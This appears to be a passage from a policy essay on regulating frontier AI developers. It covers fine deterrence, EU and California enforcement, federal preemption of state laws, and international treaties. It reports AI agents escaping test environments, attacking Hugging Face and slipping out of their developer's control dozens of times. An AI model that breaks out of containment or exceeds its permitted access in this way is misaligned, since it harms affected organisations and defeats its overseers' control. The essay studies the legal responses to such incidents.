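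Another reason Gottheimer prefers government reviews is that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. A biological weapons expert cannot ask a model the most revealing questions if she is not allowed to know the answers. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

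An agency's weak expertise is a serious objection to letting it set detailed standards or promise that an approved model is safe, but a weaker objection to letting it stop a model after an obvious failure. The officials who read that 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face did not need a new test to know that something had gone wrong. A legislature could therefore create the emergency power to stop a model first, keep developers liable throughout, and require approval once the agency can name the tests a model has to pass. Anyone who shares Wiblin's view that full recursive self-improvement might begin by the summer of 2027 will find that order too slow.

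## Setting penalties and choosing the level of government

Most breaches of an AI law will be less serious than releasing a dangerous model. A developer may report an incident late or skip a test it promised in its framework, and taking its model off the market would be excessive. Legislators usually provide fines for such cases, so they have to decide how large a fine must be to change a company's behaviour.

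### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that it will have to pay a fine, F is the size of the fine, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. The left side is the expected penalty from the game between two developers.

Suppose a developer with worldwide annual turnover of $20 billion skips a round of testing that the law requires. The EU AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine in this case is $600 million. If the developer has a one-in-ten chance of paying that, its expected fine is $60 million, or about 1.1 days of turnover.

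California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Law | Maximum fine for Dogwood | Expected fine at one in ten | Time Dogwood takes to earn the expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $60 million | 1.1 days |
| California SB 53, per violation | $1 million | $100,000 | 2.6 minutes |
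| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | 2.6 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 | 7.9 minutes |

Whether these fines deter Dogwood depends on how much it gains by skipping the test. If it can release a model two weeks early and earn an extra $200 million, the EU maximum deters it only if the chance of paying is above one in three. A single California fine would not deter it even if it were certain, because $1 million is half a percent of the gain. For the fines to exceed the gain, the state would have to prove more than 200 violations, and a judge might have to decide whether releasing a model without a promised test counts as one violation or a new one every day.

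A flat cap also burdens smaller companies more. Dogwood brings in enough revenue to cover a $1 million fine in 26 minutes, while Alder, with annual revenue of $600 million, needs almost 15 hours. Legislators in both states considered tougher laws. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 capped penalties at $10 million and $30 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's law lost some of its safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

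The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a government can deter violations by raising either the fine or the chance of paying it. A fine of $600 million with a 10% chance of payment has the same expected cost as a fine of $120 million with a 50% chance. The larger fine looks cheaper for the state, which needs fewer inspectors to enforce it. But better detection avoids two problems with very large fines. Officials may hesitate to impose them, and a manager who expects to leave before anyone discovers the breach may not worry about them.

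### What the calculation omits

An order to restrict or withdraw a model can cost a company more than the fine. If Dogwood made a fifth of its sales in the EU, a 30-day restriction there would cost it about $330 million in revenue, more than half the maximum fine. SB 53 gives California no power to issue such orders. If the breach becomes public, a company may also lose business customers who worry about their own data.

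Lawsuits under older laws add to the risk. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they had concealed ChatGPT's dangers, and its attorney general called the suit the first of its kind by a state (Fortune, 2026). By mid-November at least eight states were suing the company over harm from its chatbot, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

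California's suit asks a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices it challenges. If Dogwood must give up its gain as well as pay the fine, it will obey when p × (F + G) > G. With a gain of $200 million and the EU maximum fine, the chance of having to pay that is needed to deter Dogwood falls from one in three to one in four. With a $1 million fine, the chance needed is still 99.5%, because a company that is caught loses little more than the gain itself.

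California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, calculated partly by counting individual brochures and other communications as violations. A developer could therefore owe far more under this law than under SB 53.

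### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer.

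Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office wrote to them about their agents' intrusions because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The first case may therefore depend on the gap in the definition of a serious incident.

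A request for information does not show that a company broke the law, and by early December the Commission had announced no fine or restriction under these rules. It has imposed large fines elsewhere, including a total of €890 million on Google in July under a law on digital markets. It is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). All three should raise the chance of detecting a breach.

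### Enforcement in California

California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December, though a watchdog group, the Midas Project, has twice accused OpenAI of violating it. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by models with that rating, and the group said OpenAI had released the model without them.

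OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report that accompanied the model (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company admitted that it had no definitive test for whether a model could work this independently. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

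The case shows how hard it can be to enforce a promise that a company wrote for itself. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, a developer could avoid liability by explaining an unclear clause on the day of a release. Rejecting that reading would give companies a strong reason to write their frameworks more carefully. In September, the Midas Project made a second, simpler accusation that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

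California's most serious action so far relies mainly on laws other than SB 53. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents. He said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" not to carry out or enable cyberattacks, including while testing their models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. It does not cite SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to rely on breaches of other statutes.

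The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has provided little beyond public material in response to the state's subpoenas. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the AP that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on its incidents and would continue to work with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

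The nuisance claim fills a gap in the law on deception because Hugging Face doesn't have to show that it relied on OpenAI's assurances. A public nuisance is a harm to the community, so a judge can order those responsible to stop without that proof. But courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid maker and reversed a $465 million judgment.

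*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, considers the gap in its coverage a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). New York has no enforcement record because its law takes effect in January 2027.

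### The dispute over preemption

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law when they conflict. Congress can therefore set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than the federal law does, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand. In AI, most of the argument is about which one Congress should choose.

The Trump administration wants what it calls a "minimally burdensome national standard". In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Federal rules would also override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict, under the FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures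 is a statute. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has authority to cancel a state law.

Pressure can still work without that authority. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier developers. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and xAI.

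Developers take different positions on state laws. xAI challenged one in court, while OpenAI asked California to strengthen one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants one standard for all 50 states. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

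The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Few of these laws concern frontier developers, and the California and New York statutes largely match, so the totals overstate how hard it is for those developers to comply with state rules. The complaint is more convincing for other subjects. Matt Schruers, who heads the association, gave the example of online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Frontier developers could face similar difficulty if twenty states each wrote their own audit rules.

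State officials of both parties have resisted preemption. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a House draft that would have suspended state laws for three years. Fiefia, who signed their letter, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

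The FRONTIER Act's July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what California, New York and Illinois require. Trahan's November revision would preserve state laws that are more protective, while the Senate's September draft would override state laws (Stan).

If federal law sets a floor, someone must decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal law required developers to report incidents within 72 hours but covered only incidents that cause deaths. A state law that allowed 15 days but covered every escape would be weaker on timing and stronger on scope. A judge could reach different results by comparing the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying the method or listing the state provisions it means to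 keep.

### What the November elections changed

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January 2027. A ceiling on state laws now looks less likely, because many opponents of the ceiling belong to the party that will control the agenda.

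A Democratic bill on frontier AI still needs Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Trump has objected to anything that might slow the industry, and lawmakers have not agreed on preemption (Associated Press).

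Recent elections also don't clearly show how voters want AI developers to be regulated. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. But both the poll and the measures involve data centres, and someone worried about electricity bills may have no opinion on whether developers should hire auditors.

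If Congress deadlocks, the state laws stay in force. Companies that want a single national rule therefore need a federal statute more than opponents of such a rule do, and they may have to accept stricter duties to get one. The president could still veto a bill that lacked the preemption he wants, and his administration could continue to challenge state laws in court.

The states may act first. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Enforcement doesn't depend only on Democrats, since Florida's Republican attorney general brought the first state suit against OpenAI.

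### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed it under President Biden. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, so signing alone is not enough. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

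The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop and use AI. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures", so a frontier developer has no obligations until a national legislature creates some. The convention excludes national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The convention might therefore cover an escape like the one at OpenAI, but it sets no fines. Its parties report to one another and meet to discuss progress.

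### The US-China dialogue

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The announcement imposed no duties on developers in either country.

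A channel between governments can still be useful without binding anyone. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a state attack. If American officials knew about the escape, they could quickly call to explain what had happened and help both sides shut the agents down. The channel's usefulness would therefore depend on national laws that require developers to report incidents.

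### Proposals for a treaty or a UN body

In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed seven measures, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. Neither can regulate a company. Writing in the Mail & Guardian, Ohemeng-Boamah sees such bodies as a way to build trust without "a cumbersome world regulator". He wants African governments to use the UN to press for compulsory incident reports, common safety tests, and a formal voice for countries that have no frontier laboratories.

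Others have asked for more. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would limit the computing power used in training and require large clusters of chips to be monitored. Pope Francis's request for a binding treaty and Pope Leo's for international institutions are more general.

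The main difficulty with an international limit is verifying that countries keep to it. Each country would have to accept a limit that could put it at a military or commercial disadvantage, and trust that the others were keeping to it too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

Large data centres are hard to hide, but a government could attract less attention by training on fewer chips for longer. The hypothetical run of 3 × 10^26 operations described earlier used 100,000 chips for 87 days. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, these would draw 140 megawatts, enough to attract attention. With 20,000 chips, the same training would take about 14 months and draw only 28 megawatts. An inspector who found the chips would also need to know whether they were training a model or answering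 customers' questions. A copied model would be easy to hide because it fits on a few disks.

Only a few companies make advanced chips, which should help inspectors count them, but the American experience with export controls is not encouraging. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. They also describe a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on such chips abroad. The Commerce Department moved to restrict both in November 2026, and Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A treaty would need much better records of chips, and China would have to admit inspectors too.

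These problems are most serious for a limit on development, where one secret violation could defeat the purpose. They matter less for a shared definition of an incident or a common test, because a country loses little if another country ignores the definition or test. Governments could start with these shared standards and gain some experience checking one another's claims.

### Which duties suit which level

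California's SB 53 prevents its cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The state is denying them a power that it defends for itself against the federal government. It can justify this because cities have even less expertise than the state. But by the same reasoning, federal rules would be preferable to California's once Congress passes adequate ones.

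Fiefia compares states to laboratories because they can try different approaches. Illinois required audits after California had required only disclosure, and other legislatures can see which works better. A federal agency can use classified information and apply one rule to every developer nationwide, but its mistakes affect the whole country at once. Only an international body could set rules for all the leading countries, but it is also the slowest to reach agreement and the easiest to defy.

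| Duty | Most suitable level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing AI products for schools and public services; approving data centre sites | Local | Residents live with the results and can judge them |
| Protecting children and victims of fraud or deepfakes | State, above a national minimum | States already have the courts and consumer agencies for this |
| Publishing safety frameworks and hiring auditors | National; state until Congress acts | One document can serve the whole country |
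| Testing for weapons risks; stopping a release | National, or the EU for its market | These need secret information, expert staff and power over the developer |
| Warning other countries of an escaped agent | International, between governments | Harm can cross a border within minutes |
| Limiting training or research | International, carried out by national inspectors | A country that acts alone may fall behind without making others safer |

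One level of government can write a rule that other levels help enforce. Suppose a federal agency, California and New York each had a one-in-ten chance of detecting a breach, independently of one another. The chance that at least one would detect it is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. The true figure would be lower, since all three would rely on some of the same evidence. Congress could still set one national standard and let state attorneys general sue under it, as they already can under several federal consumer laws. Dogwood would then have one rule to follow, and more officials might catch a breach.
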